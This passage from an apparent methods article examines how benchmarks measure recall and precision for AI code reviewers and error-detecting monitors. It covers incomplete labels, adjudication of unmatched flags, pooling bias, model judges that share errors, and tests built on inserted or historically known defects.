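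The larger reference set has its own bias. All five models that Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested had also proposed issues for the labels, so issues that these models can find were more likely to enter the reference set. This probably raises their measured recall, which was highest for GPT-5.2, at 47%.

### Fifty pull requests labelled several times

The offline part of *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tests AI code reviewers on the same 50 pull requests and scores them against 136 labelled issues. Greptile, which sells a code reviewer, created the first version of this test with one known bug per pull request. Augment, another vendor, added more issues, and the CodeReviewBench team then revised the labels. Each new pass found real issues that the previous one had missed. Qodo, a third vendor, lists 173 issues for the offline test on its page *AI code review benchmarks*,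 so the set may have grown again.

Greptile reported that its tool caught 82% of the bugs in its own test, but the tool scored 45% when Augment ran a test on the same five repositories. Both figures appear in Jai (2026), *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, a survey published by a competing vendor. If the 87 issues added to the original 50 bugs explained the whole difference, the tool would have caught 41 of the original bugs and about 21 of the added issues (24%). They probably explain only part of it, because Augment also applied its own scoring rules.

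To look for further gaps, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues collected 20 tools' comments that matched no label and grouped those with similar wording. In 41 groups, at least three independent families of tools raised the same concern. Many of the groups the researchers inspected described real bugs. For example, six tools pointed out code that would crash if a value was missing, and five found a place where an attacker could insert malicious code into a web page.

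The researchers warn that tools may share biases from their training, so agreement between them does not prove that a concern is valid. Annotators may also have left out some minor issues on purpose.

Missing labels can make recall look too high or too low. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues conclude that they make it look too high because the denominator is too small, but a missing label can also leave an issue the tool caught out of the numerator. The median commercial tool caught 46.7% of the labelled issues, or about 64. If all 41 concerns were valid and evaluators added them to the reference set, this tool's recall would fall to 36% had it raised none of them, or rise to 59% had it raised them all.

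Most tools probably raised fewer than half of the 41 concerns, since a concern qualified if at least three tool families raised it. The conclusion is therefore likely to hold for a typical tool, but measured recall would be too low for a tool that raised most of the unlabelled concerns. This method cannot find problems that neither annotators nor tools noticed, and those would lower every tool's true recall.

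The reference set also contains issues that perhaps should not be there. All 20 tools missed six of the labelled issues, and four of those are minor points of style that experienced reviewers would usually skip. At least three other labels are wrong or debatable. One marks a Python 3.13 feature as a problem in a project written for that version. Removing the four style points would raise the median tool's recall only to about 48%, so the real problems left out of the set could matter more.

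### Counting what developers fixed

The online part of CodeReviewBench replaces expert labels with the actions of developers. It draws on public pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and covers more than 500,000 of them and 18 tools. An AI judge, GPT-5 Nano, processes each one in three steps:

1. It lists the suggestions that the tool made.
2. It lists the issues that the developer fixed after the review.
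3. It decides which suggestions match which fixes.

Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixed issues that match a suggestion. Over half of the pull requests show no human activity after the tool's review, so the researchers score only those where a person later added a comment or commit (a saved change to the code). They also exclude pull requests opened by bots and limit how many can come from the same author and repository.

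Whether developers act on a suggestion is a useful signal because they know their projects and have to work with the result. It is also hard for a vendor to manipulate on this scale. But developers may agree with a suggestion and postpone the work, or fix the problem in a later pull request. The benchmark counts the suggestion as useless in both cases. It also leaves out any problem that neither the tool nor the developer noticed.

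With this last gap, a tool's own flags can create the labels it is scored against. Suppose a pull request has ten problems, and the developer would have fixed two of them without help. A tool flags three others, and the developer fixes those as well. Measured against the five fixes, the tool's recall is 60%, although it found only 30% of the problems. If the developer had ignored the three flags, the same review would have had a measured recall of zero.

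To check their judge, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues had three AI models from different companies match the same lists of suggestions and fixes. The models largely agreed (kappa 0.86). When each model also created the lists, their scores for individual pull requests agreed less closely, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.81. Experts repeated the matching for 125 suggestions, were certain about 111, and agreed with the judge on 95 of those 111 (85.6%). The experts worked from the judge's list of fixes, so this check would not reveal a fix that the judge had overlooked.

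Experts also assessed 150 of the tools' comments without seeing what the developers had done, and judged 60.7% to be real issues. Tools whose comments the experts judged more accurate tended to have higher online precision (rank correlation 0.69 across 11 tools), which supports developer action as a measure of precision. There is no comparable check on recall, because nobody independently reviewed the pull requests for issues the tools had missed.

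### Why precision rankings carried over

Eleven tools appear in both parts of the benchmark. The table shows how well their online and offline rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.019 |
| Recall | 0.53 | 0.096 |
| F-score (β = 1) | −0.05 | 0.873 |

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the denominators of the two measures. Precision is always calculated over the tool's own flags, and trivial or speculative flags tend to count as wrong both online and offline, because developers ignore them and experts did not label them. Recall is calculated over the issues that developers chose to fix in the online part, and over those that experts chose to label in the offline part. A fix that depends on knowledge of the project may appear only in the online list, while a valid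 issue that the developer postponed may appear only in the offline one.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that recall rankings do not carry over is weak. Eleven tools are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.53 from one of 0.69. The 95% interval for the precision correlation alone runs from 0.12 to 0.94.

The F-score result probably also arises because the F-score depends more on whichever of precision and recall is lower. Precision averaged 1.53 times recall online and 0.78 times recall offline, so the F-score mainly reflects recall online and precision offline. Some tools do well on only one of the two. CodeRabbit, for example, had the highest online recall of 15 tools but ranked 14th on precision.

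The precision figures can be inaccurate even when the ranking is stable. The median tool's offline precision was 44.5%, while experts considered 60.7% of comments in the online sample to be real issues. The two samples contain different pull requests and tools, but missing labels would produce a gap in this direction.

Several of the researchers work for companies with a stake in the results. Most are at Martian, which funded the study and maintains the benchmark. One works at Greptile and another at Augment. The benchmark ranks both companies' tools and uses their earlier data, which the team says it audited and revised independently. In July, Butler (2026) advertised on Greptile's website that the tool ranked first in the online F-score ranking, and called the benchmark independent. The paper's figures for March and April placed Greptile sixth of 11 by F-score, so they do not obviously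 favour it.

### Human review comments as labels

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) uses comments that human reviewers wrote on 350 pull requests before any benchmark existed. It excludes pull requests in which AI tools wrote more than 30% of the comments, so the labels should not favour problems that AI finds easily. In a test on 100 of the pull requests, eight models given little more than the code change found 21% to 31% of the human-flagged issues, though the abstract gives the lower figure as 15%.

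These labels leave out any problem that reviewers overlooked or did not think worth a comment. If they covered 26% of the real problems, the upper limit from AACR-Bench, a measured recall of 31% could mean a true recall anywhere from 8% to 82%.

Kumar concludes that AI review remains far below human experts, but no humans were tested. He estimates a gap of 20 to 40 percentage points by assuming that a second human reviewer would find 50% to 70% of the labelled issues. The instructions may also have limited the models' recall, because they asked for four to six issues per pull request. If people had left 25 comments on a pull request, six flags could match at most 24% of them under the benchmark's one-to-one rule.

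The benchmark partly allows for missing labels. An AI judge calls a flag "confirmed" if a human raised the same issue, "plausible" if it is factually correct but matches no human comment, and "fabricated" if it is false. Plausible flags are not penalized as fabrications, but they can still lower the overall score, which gives recall a weight of 0.40, precision 0.25 and efficiency (confirmed flags divided by all flags) 0.05. A separate penalty applies if more than 70% of flags are plausible.

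With the usual calculation of precision, these three terms give monitor A 0.48 points and monitor B 0.15. If all ten problems were labelled, monitor A would get 0.50 and monitor B 0.54. The penalty for plausible flags would widen monitor B's deficit under the incomplete labels, because five of its six flags match no label. Recognising that an unmatched flag may be valid therefore does not correct the ranking if the score still rewards only matches.

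### Reporting recall without precision

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, avoid part of this problem by not reporting precision for the reviewers they test. They asked whether an AI reviewer finds more problems when it can read the trajectory, a record of the messages, commands and test results that a coding agent produced while writing the code. They created 882 reference comments to use as labels by having GPT-5.6 Sol compare 339 AI-written code changes with reference solutions that the reviewers never saw.

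Mean recall was 23.0% when the reviewer saw only the code change and the surrounding code. It rose to 25.9% with the full trajectory and to 30.4% with the best of four other ways of using the trajectory. In the best one, the reviewer first turned the trajectory into a list of questions, each linked to the event that prompted it.

The researchers argue that counting an unmatched comment as a false positive would be misleading, because the comment may still be valid. They are right that the measured precision would be too low. But missing labels also affect recall, and without precision, a reader can't tell whether a method found more problems just by raising more flags. The paper's comment counts, which the table adds up over six combinations of coding model and review tool, help to answer that question.

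| What the reviewer used | Comments raised | Reference comments matched | Matches per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 1,945 | 428 | 22 |
| Messages from the trajectory | 1,890 | 545 | 29 |
| Questions linked to events | 1,994 | 574 | 29 |
| Code first, then the trajectory | 2,145 | 505 | 24 |

Reviewers given the messages raised 3% fewer comments than those given only the code but matched 27% more reference comments, so extra comments do not explain the gain. The last column is not precision, because one comment can match several reference comments and several comments can match the same one.

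True recall may have risen by less than measured recall. GPT-5.6 Sol had the original task description when it wrote the reference comments. Reviewers given the trajectory could also find that description there, but reviewers given only the code could not. The labels may therefore favour problems that are easier to see with the task description. If the labels covered 40% of real problems and recall on unlabelled problems had not changed, the largest measured gain, 7.3 percentage points, would mean a gain of only 2.9 points in true recall.

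GPT-5.6 Sol also reviewed the code and matched the comments to the labels, so shared errors may have raised measured recall for every method.

Luo and colleagues tested their way of creating labels on 100 pull requests that people had written and reviewed. GPT-5.5 compared the first version of each with the merged version and recovered 81% of 126 human comments on average. This was probably easier than comparing an agent's code with a reference solution, because the merged versions could include the changes that reviewers had asked for, while a reference solution may differ simply because its author chose another design. The 81% is also not an estimate of coverage, since the human reviewers may have missed problems too.

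A third option is to report precision and explain its limits. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test with 150 planted errors and states that a correct finding of any other defect counts as a false positive. If the planted errors are real and the matching is accurate, the reported precision is a lower bound on true precision. Evaluators can raise that bound by judging each unmatched flag.

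## Judging the flags that match no label

People or a model can review the unmatched flags to separate valid finds from false alarms. This review, called adjudication, reduces low coverage bias without requiring a list of every valid answer, because the reviewers only consider answers that monitors gave.

Checking whether unmatched flags are valid can overturn a result. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), language models looked for any factual error in an answer, but the labels recorded only whether the answer had adopted one particular false claim. People reviewed 25 flags that these labels counted as false positives. In 22 cases, the model had found a different, real error. In two, the label was wrong, and one case was unclear.

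### The procedure

Adjudication has five steps:

1. Collect the flags that matched no label, from every monitor in the test.
2. Hide which monitor raised each flag.
3. Judge whether each flag describes a real problem, using the original annotators' definition of a problem.
4. Merge flags that describe the same problem, and check whether the reference set already contains that problem in another form.
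5. Update the counts.

Judges who can see where a flag came from may defer to it. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on finding unsupported statements in news summaries. Two of the researchers then re-judged cases where the models and the benchmark's label did not all agree. They could see the label and both models' explanations. Where both models contradicted the label, their final verdict agreed with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on another. After the re-judging, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the first dataset rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

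The models may well have been right, but this design cannot separate good detection from persuasive explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that the explanations can influence decisions. The models' predictions also counted directly when the two adjudicators could not agree. A majority of five labels then decided the case: the original label, the two models' predictions and the two adjudicators' labels. If both models agreed, the support of one adjudicator was enough.

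Hiding the explanation altogether is also risky, because the judge may overlook something it would have pointed out. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, addressed this by using two stages. Medical experts judged passages from chatbot answers to health questions, then read comments from earlier annotators and GPT-5 and could revise their verdicts. The experts found an error in 65% of cases at first and in 85% after reading the comments. About a third of their initial "no error" verdicts changed. Some comments probably revealed real errors, and others may have persuaded experts to accept errors that weren't there, but comparing the two stages shows how many verdicts depend on the comments.

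Reviewers' definition of a problem can also differ from the original annotators'. Cecil and Freedman had medical experts review GPT-5's flags on MedExpert, an existing set of labelled medical answers. The experts confirmed 78% of the flags that matched no label. Some of the confirmed errors, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, were unlikely to harm anyone, and the original annotators may not have been looking for them. Adding these errors to the reference set would change what recall measures.

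Adjudicators also disagree with each other. Two medical experts judging the same passage agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. GPT-5's recall was 71% when the medical experts adjudicated and 80% when the fact-checkers did.

### Updating the counts

Suppose the reference set has ten problems and a monitor's flags match six of them. If the judges then accept two of the monitor's unmatched flags as valid, recall depends on which problems those two flags identify.

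| What the two valid flags are | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet judged | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Other ways of catching two labelled problems | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Two new problems | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Two descriptions of one new problem | 7 | 4 | 64% |

If n is the number of labelled problems, m the number already matched, a the number of other labelled problems caught in a different form and b the number of new problems, then

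recall = (m + a + b) / (n + b)

Mistakes are likely in the "Missed" column. Suppose both flags were valid corrections of labelled problems, worded differently from the references. An evaluator who changes them from false positives to true positives must also remove two misses. Otherwise two problems count as both caught and missed, which makes the totals eight caught and four missed, and recall 67% instead of 80%. Two valid flags for new problems would also give 67%, so a reader can't spot the error from the final figure. Precision doesn't reveal the error either, since it rises by the same amount whether or not the evaluator removes the misses.

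Adjudicating a monitor's own flags can never lower its recall under this formula. Each new problem confirmed this way adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, which raises any fraction below 100%. Problems that the monitor missed enter the reference set only if someone else reports them.

### Whose finds enter the reference set

An evaluator who judges only one monitor's unmatched flags favours that monitor. Suppose monitors A, B and C are equally good. Each matches six of the ten labelled problems and also finds three real, unlabelled problems that the other two missed.

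| Flags adjudicated | Problems in the reference set | A's recall | B's recall | C's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A's | 13 | 69% | 46% | 46% |
| A's and B's | 16 | 56% | 56% | 38% |
| All three | 19 | 47% | 47% | 47% |

Pooling the problems found by all three monitors restores the tie, but it still leaves out any problem that none of them found. If the items contained 30 problems, each monitor's true recall would be 30%, not 47%. A new monitor added to the test later would also have the same disadvantage as C.

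Researchers who test search engines have long used pooling because they cannot judge every document in a large collection. They take the top results from several systems and have people judge only those. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) notes that pooling finds most of the relevant documents only if the pool is deep enough and the systems are diverse enough. A pool may not be diverse enough to evaluate a new kind of system. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020), Yilmaz and Mitra simulated pools built only from traditional search systems and found that they could bias the evaluation of systems based on deep learning. A pool of flags from small text classifiers would probably be similarly unfair to a reviewing tool that runs code.

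The size of the bias depends on how much the systems' results overlap. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) describes a test with six families of search system. For each family in turn, the researchers treated the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. This reversed the order of 8 pairs of systems on one dataset, 10 on another and 1 on a third. It reversed none on a fourth, where the families found much the same documents. Judging the new documents whenever a system was added removed all 19 reversals. Using this method for monitors means recalculating the older monitors' recall each time a monitor is added, because the reference set has grown.

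Cecil and Freedman measured the advantage for an AI monitor directly. GPT-5's flags had helped determine which passages the adjudicators saw. The researchers then ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times, without adjudicating the new flags. The table shows scores against labels that include the medical experts' verdicts, with medians for the new runs.

| | Recall | Precision |
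|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 run that contributed to the pool | 71% | 90% |
| New GPT-5 runs | 67% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash runs | 59% | 83% |

Apart from whether they contributed to the pool, the GPT-5 runs differ only by random variation, so contributing raised recall by about four points and precision by about eight. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini is harder to interpret because a new GPT-5 run tends to find the same problems as the old one. GPT-5 may therefore benefit from the pool even when its latest flags are not in it.

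These differences are small compared with the effect of adjudicating at all. Before adjudication, the only passages labelled as errors were the six that every annotator had marked. GPT-5 caught five of them, but its precision was 2%. Part of the rise in precision to 90% after adjudication comes from the choice of passages, because the earlier reference set left out the 402 passages on which annotators disagreed.

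### Automating the judgment for corrections

People cannot judge every unmatched correction each time a developer changes a system. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JELV*, automated the task for grammar correction. JELV, short for Judge of Edit-Level Validity, accepts an edit only if it meets three criteria:

- **Grammaticality:** the edited sentence has no grammatical errors.
- **Faithfulness:** the edit keeps the intended meaning or makes it clearer.
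- **Fluency:** the edit makes the sentence read better, either by fixing an error or by smoothing awkward wording.

A harmless synonym fails the last test. To isolate each edit, the researchers made the rest of the sentence match the reference, so a judge saw two versions that differed in only one place.

The researchers collected 2,797 such pairs, of which 1,459 count as valid. The quality of these labels varies. Three annotators judged 1,118 pairs in up to two independent rounds and a discussion, and a single expert checked another 844. The remaining 835 came from existing human references, which the researchers accepted as valid without a new judgment. More than half of the valid labels therefore rest on the assumption that a reference is always right. The edits came from human corrections and revisions, so a judge may do worse on the mistakes that AI systems make.

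The more accurate version of JELV is a chain of three language models. DeepSeek-V3 explains and judges the edit, GPT-4o reviews that explanation and verdict, and Qwen-Max reviews GPT-4o's output. Accuracy rose from 84% after the first model to 90% after the second and 91% after the third. The reported precision, recall and accuracy are consistent only if about 32% of the tested edits were valid, compared with 52% of the whole collection. A judge that rejected every edit would have been right 68% of the time, so the 91% is less impressive than it would be on a balanced test.

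Because the chain is expensive to run, Zhan and colleagues used its verdicts on 12,416 other pairs to train a small classifier. When the classifier accepts an edit, it is right 85% of the time. Its accuracy is 79% and its F0.5 is 82%. These figures imply that it accepts about 72% of valid edits and about 14% of invalid ones. If only 30% of a system's unmatched edits were valid, the share of accepted edits that are valid would fall from 85% to about 69%.

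### What happens to the misses

When JELV accepts an edit, that edit changes from a false positive to a true positive. Whether the reference's own correction of the same error still counts as a miss depends on the counting rule. Zhan and colleagues illustrate their rule with a sentence in which the reference corrects four errors. The system corrects one as the reference does, repairs another badly and leaves a third alone. For the fourth, it changes "a day habit" to "an everyday habit", where the reference has "a daily habit", and JELV accepts the edit.

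| Counting rule | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEME, before JELV | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| CLEME, after JELV | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Every unrepaired error is a miss, before JELV | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| The same, after JELV, with the miss cleared | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| The same, after JELV, with the miss left in place | 2 | 3 | 40% |

JELV uses the independent scoring that Ye and colleagues designed for CLEME, which does not count an unmatched repair as a miss. JELV therefore had no miss to remove for "a day habit", and recall is 67% even though the system repaired only two of the four errors. An evaluator who used JELV's verdicts with ERRANT would have a miss to remove.

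When JELV accepts an edit to text that the reference left alone, the system that made the edit gains a true positive, but systems that didn't make it do not gain a miss. Each system is in effect scored against the original labels plus its own accepted edits, so a system could raise its recall by making many small improvements to sentences that were already correct.

Zhan and colleagues checked their method by comparing its ranking of 12 correction systems with a human ranking based on individual edits. On social-media texts, the correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.64 for CLEME and 0.95 for a language model that scores corrections directly. JELV's verdicts account for only part of this gain, because the final score also includes an adjustable penalty for unnecessary changes and a measure of fluency from GPT-2, an older language model. Removing the reclassification lowered agreement when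 the researchers compared individual sentences. But they tuned the weight on fluency for each comparison. When they added two fluent human rewrites to the ranking, the weight that maximised the Pearson correlation was 1.00 in both text domains. At that weight, the edit counts and JELV's verdicts have no effect on the score.

### Who decided the 1,730 cases

A panel of models and people costs less than people alone and is easier to trust than models alone. Labib and colleagues used one to judge the 1,730 GPT-4o corrections that differed from the references. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each judged whether GPT-4o's correction was better, the reference was better or both were equally valid. If they agreed, their verdict was final. If they disagreed, two experienced grammar annotators decided without knowing which correction came from GPT-4o.

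Overall, the panel preferred GPT-4o's correction in 35.6% of cases and the reference in 26.2%, and considered them equally valid in 38.2%. Readers can work out from the published percentages which panel members made which decisions.

| | GPT-4o better | Equally valid | Reference better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the two models | 534 | 237 | 342 | 1,113 |
| Decided by people | 82 | 423 | 112 | 617 |
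| All | 616 | 660 | 454 | 1,730 |

The claim that GPT-4o often improves on the reference rests mainly on the model judges, which gave 534 of the 616 verdicts in GPT-4o's favour. People preferred the reference slightly more often than GPT-4o's version. But they saw only the cases on which the model judges disagreed, many of which were probably close calls, so their preference doesn't prove that the model judges were biased.

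The broader finding that most corrections were at least as good as the reference is more reliable. The model judges reached that verdict in 69% of their cases and people in 82% of theirs. Labib and colleagues report that the model judges agreed with human experts 82% of the time. If 18% of the 1,113 shared verdicts were wrong, and every mistake favoured GPT-4o, the overall share would fall from 74% to about 62%.

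These percentages do not show how much GPT-4o's recall would rise, because that depends on how many of the accepted corrections fixed errors that the references also corrected and how many changed text that the references left alone.

### When the judge shares the monitor's errors

A model judge may accept a false alarm for the same reason the monitor raised it. Suppose a monitor matches 60 of 100 labelled problems and raises 50 other flags, of which 20 describe unlabelled problems and 30 are wrong.

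| Judge | Valid flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 67% | 73% |
| Accepts 90% of valid and 10% of wrong flags | 18 | 3 | 67% | 74% |
| Accepts 90% of valid and 50% of wrong flags | 18 | 15 | 70% | 85% |

The judge's ordinary mistakes nearly cancel out, but mistakes it shares with the monitor raise measured precision by 12 points. Recall rises less because each accepted flag enlarges the reference set. Shared mistakes also lower the measured recall of other monitors. A monitor that matched 60 labels and raised none of these flags would have a recall of 50% with the accurate judge and 45% with the judge that shares the first monitor's errors, because it is counted as missing 15 problems that do not exist.

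Adding more model judges may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares several judges that apply written scoring criteria. One of them, the Decider, gave 84 confident but wrong answers. The median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 73 of those cases. Some of these may reflect faulty labels, which would make good judges appear to err together. Even so, agreement between models is weak evidence that a verdict is right. The panel used by Labib and colleagues sent a case to people only when its two models disagreed, so nobody would have reviewed a mistake that both models made.

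The usual answer to this objection is to have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a model judged whether two editing requests would lead to the same edit. Without seeing the model's verdicts, one person then judged 100 pairs, half of which the model had accepted. The two agreed on 93, which puts the true agreement rate for pairs sampled this way between about 86% and 97%. The experts who checked CodeReviewBench's judge agreed with it somewhat less often.

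A high rate of agreement can still hide a bias towards one monitor. What matters is how often the judge accepts that monitor's wrong flags. Let s be the share of valid flags that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong ones. Then

share of flags that are valid = (share accepted − f) / (s − f)

Suppose JELV's classifier accepted 40% of a system's unmatched edits. If it accepts 72% of valid edits and 14% of invalid ones, about 45% of the unmatched edits would be valid. If it shared some of the system's errors and accepted 30% of invalid edits, only 24% would be valid. The general test of the classifier doesn't measure how often it accepts this system's invalid edits, so people have to check edits from the system.

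In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini-2.5-Pro judged whether solutions with correct final answers had reached them by faulty reasoning. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of experts (F-score 0.90) and tested whether it was more lenient towards solutions from their own training method. They found that it was not.

Human checks can therefore measure shared errors if the checkers do not make the same errors as the monitors and the sample contains enough wrong flags. Estimating f to within ten percentage points takes about 100 wrong flags from each monitor. With 25, the margin is about 20 points, which is too wide to distinguish an f of 14% from one of 30%.

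## Testing monitors on errors known in advance

Adjudication can only add problems that some monitor or person has reported. To get a complete list of problems, evaluators can put errors into an item themselves, or use an item whose defect was discovered later and has a known fix. In both cases, they know before the monitor runs what it should find.

Suppose an evaluator takes a correct summary of the library notice and changes "4 May" to "6 May". The evaluator makes 50 such changes to different summaries, and a monitor flags 35 of them, so its recall on the inserted errors is 35/50, or 70%. Because the evaluator inserted these errors, none can be missing from the list. The evaluator also has a record of each change, which makes it easier to decide whether a flag matches one of the errors.

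The 70% applies only to the inserted errors, and natural errors may be easier or harder to catch. The summaries may also contain other real problems, which the calculation ignores, so the test cannot measure precision unless someone judges the flags that don't match an inserted error.

### Checking that an inserted error is an error

An inserted error is a fair test only if the monitor has some evidence against it. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and checked that each was detectable. For example, an edit might change a "2.25×" speed-up in the abstract to "2.5×" but leave the correct figure in the results. Changing both figures would leave a reviewer no evidence of the error. The papers were newer than the training data of the two models tested, so neither could have recognised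 an edit by remembering the original text.

Language models can insert errors with less human work, but some of their edits don't produce valid errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to insert errors into 74 research papers from eight fields. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to remove edits that looked like typos or didn't contradict anything, which left 3,365 edits. One of the researchers checked 40 of these and judged that 33 were valid errors, two were not errors and five were ambiguous.

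Measured recall depends on how reliably the inserted edits were checked. The best system in their test caught 71.6% of the inserted errors. If 17.5% of the edits (7 of 40) were not real errors, its recall on the real ones could be anywhere from 66%, if it flagged every invalid edit, to 87%, if it flagged none.

### Inserted and natural bugs in OpenAI's 2024 study

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) used inserted errors to test CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

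Raters then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. Two of their ratings resemble recall:

- **Critique-bug inclusion:** did the critique catch the specified bug?
- **Comprehensiveness:** did the critique mention every clear and severe issue?

The first rating has a known answer, and the raters could read the contractor's description of the bug. The second, comprehensiveness, covers more problems but depends on what the raters notice, so the score does not fall if the critique and the rater both miss a severe bug. Raters also scored each critique for invented bugs, trivial complaints and overall helpfulness.

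For comparison, the researchers collected natural bugs that people had already noticed while rating ChatGPT's answers. These were typically easier for people to spot than the inserted bugs and less severe on average. Neither set is a random sample of ChatGPT's mistakes, because contractors invented one set and the other contains only mistakes someone had caught.

CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors had chosen many of these bugs because an AI critic sometimes missed them, which makes the models' lead more convincing. The researchers attribute the humans' lower catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

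Raters preferred AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on natural bugs, compared with more than 80% on inserted bugs. A version of CriticGPT without its final search step missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but on natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that this version was more cautious and had less training. The type of bug may explain only part of the reversal, because the two comparisons also use different ratings.

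Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the known bug, but also more likely to contain a false claim. The search step let the researchers adjust this trade-off. It generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + length bonus × number of passages criticised

Raising the bonus increased the average number of criticised passages from two to five. The critiques became more comprehensive but also contained more spurious claims. A report of recall on a known bug should therefore also give the number of false claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

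Newer models have long since replaced those in this study, and its code samples were short. Researchers have since applied the method to full research papers and to changes in large software projects. Maja Trębacz, one of the study's lead authors, later worked on the code reviewer that OpenAI now uses widely.

### Why recall and precision come from different papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-5-based checker that looks for objective mistakes in research papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. They measured its recall and precision on separate samples.

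To measure recall, the researchers chose five papers that members of their team had co-written. They made three copies of each and inserted six mistakes into every copy, for a total of 90. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60.0% of these mistakes. To measure precision, the researchers judged all 316 flags that the checker had raised on 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%.

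Recall and precision are measured on different samples. The 60 published papers cannot be used to measure recall because nobody has a complete list of their mistakes. Precision would be misleadingly high on the altered copies because inserting mistakes gives the checker more chances to be right. On the 60 papers, the checker raised an average of 5.3 flags per paper, of which 4.4 were correct. If each paper had contained six more mistakes and the checker had found 60% of them, about 8.0 of its 8.9 flags would have been correct. Precision would have risen to 90% with the same number of false alarms.

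An F-score combining the two published figures would therefore describe neither sample. The precision figure also comes from a selected group of 60 papers, in each of which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake. Across 2,500 papers from three publication venues, the checker flagged such a mistake in only 24% to 36%, depending on the venue. Its precision could be different on papers without such a flag.

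The recall figure excludes any mistakes the five papers already contained. It is also imprecise because all 90 inserted mistakes come from so few papers. Recall ranged from 53.8% for wrong cross-references to 66.7% for mathematical mistakes, but the sample is too small to rank the categories with confidence.

### Defects that came to light later

A defect that developers really introduced, and later fixed, avoids the question of whether an invented error is realistic. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, started from SWE-bench, a collection of reported software bugs and the code changes that fixed them. They turned these bugs into a test of code reviewers in five steps:

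1. Find the lines of code that the fix removed.
2. Search the project's history for the pull request that had added those lines.
3. Discard the bug unless the lines all lead back to a single pull request.
4. Have a language model discard bugs that a reviewer could not reasonably have noticed.
5. Give the original pull request to an AI reviewer and check whether any of its comments identifies the bug.

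Of the 500 bugs in the verified part of SWE-bench, 174 remained. All of these bugs reached the finished software, so the test leaves out bugs that developers caught during review, which were probably easier to find. But steps 3 and 4 make the test easier by removing bugs that arise from several changes or require outside knowledge. The fixes are also public, so models may have seen them in training.

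The best systems found about a third of the defects overall and a larger share of the serious ones. Pereira and colleagues report that in the second version of the benchmark, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium-severity ones when it could revise its review.

Precision is not very informative when each pull request has only one known defect. The first version defined it as the share of comments that identified the known defect, which was 3.6% for GPT-5.2 in a single pass. These figures imply that the model wrote about 1,320 comments on the 174 pull requests. Even if it had caught every known defect with one comment each, its precision would have been only 13%.

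Both versions therefore also report a usefulness rate, the share of comments that either identify the known defect or make another valid point. The second version no longer reports precision. In it, three models judge the same comments, and the table shows the results for GPT-5-mini in a single pass.

| Judge | Known defects found | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.9% | 95.5% |
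| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.3% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.0% | 36.6% |

The judges largely agree on the known defects but not on usefulness. For each of the nine systems tested, their figures for known defects differed by at most about nine percentage points, while their usefulness rates differed by at least 19. They probably agree more on known defects because they have a description of each one to compare with the comments, and they have no such reference for usefulness.

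Usefulness was also less stable than recall between the two versions. Letting GPT-5.2 revise its review raised its recall from 27.0% to 32.8% in the first version and from 28.9% to 33.0% in the second. Usefulness fell from 83.6% to 66.1% in the first version but rose from 86.2% to 89.8% in the second. The change of judges does not explain this reversal, because usefulness also rose in the second version when judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only judge in the first.

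A high usefulness rate does not show that a monitor has high recall. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects.

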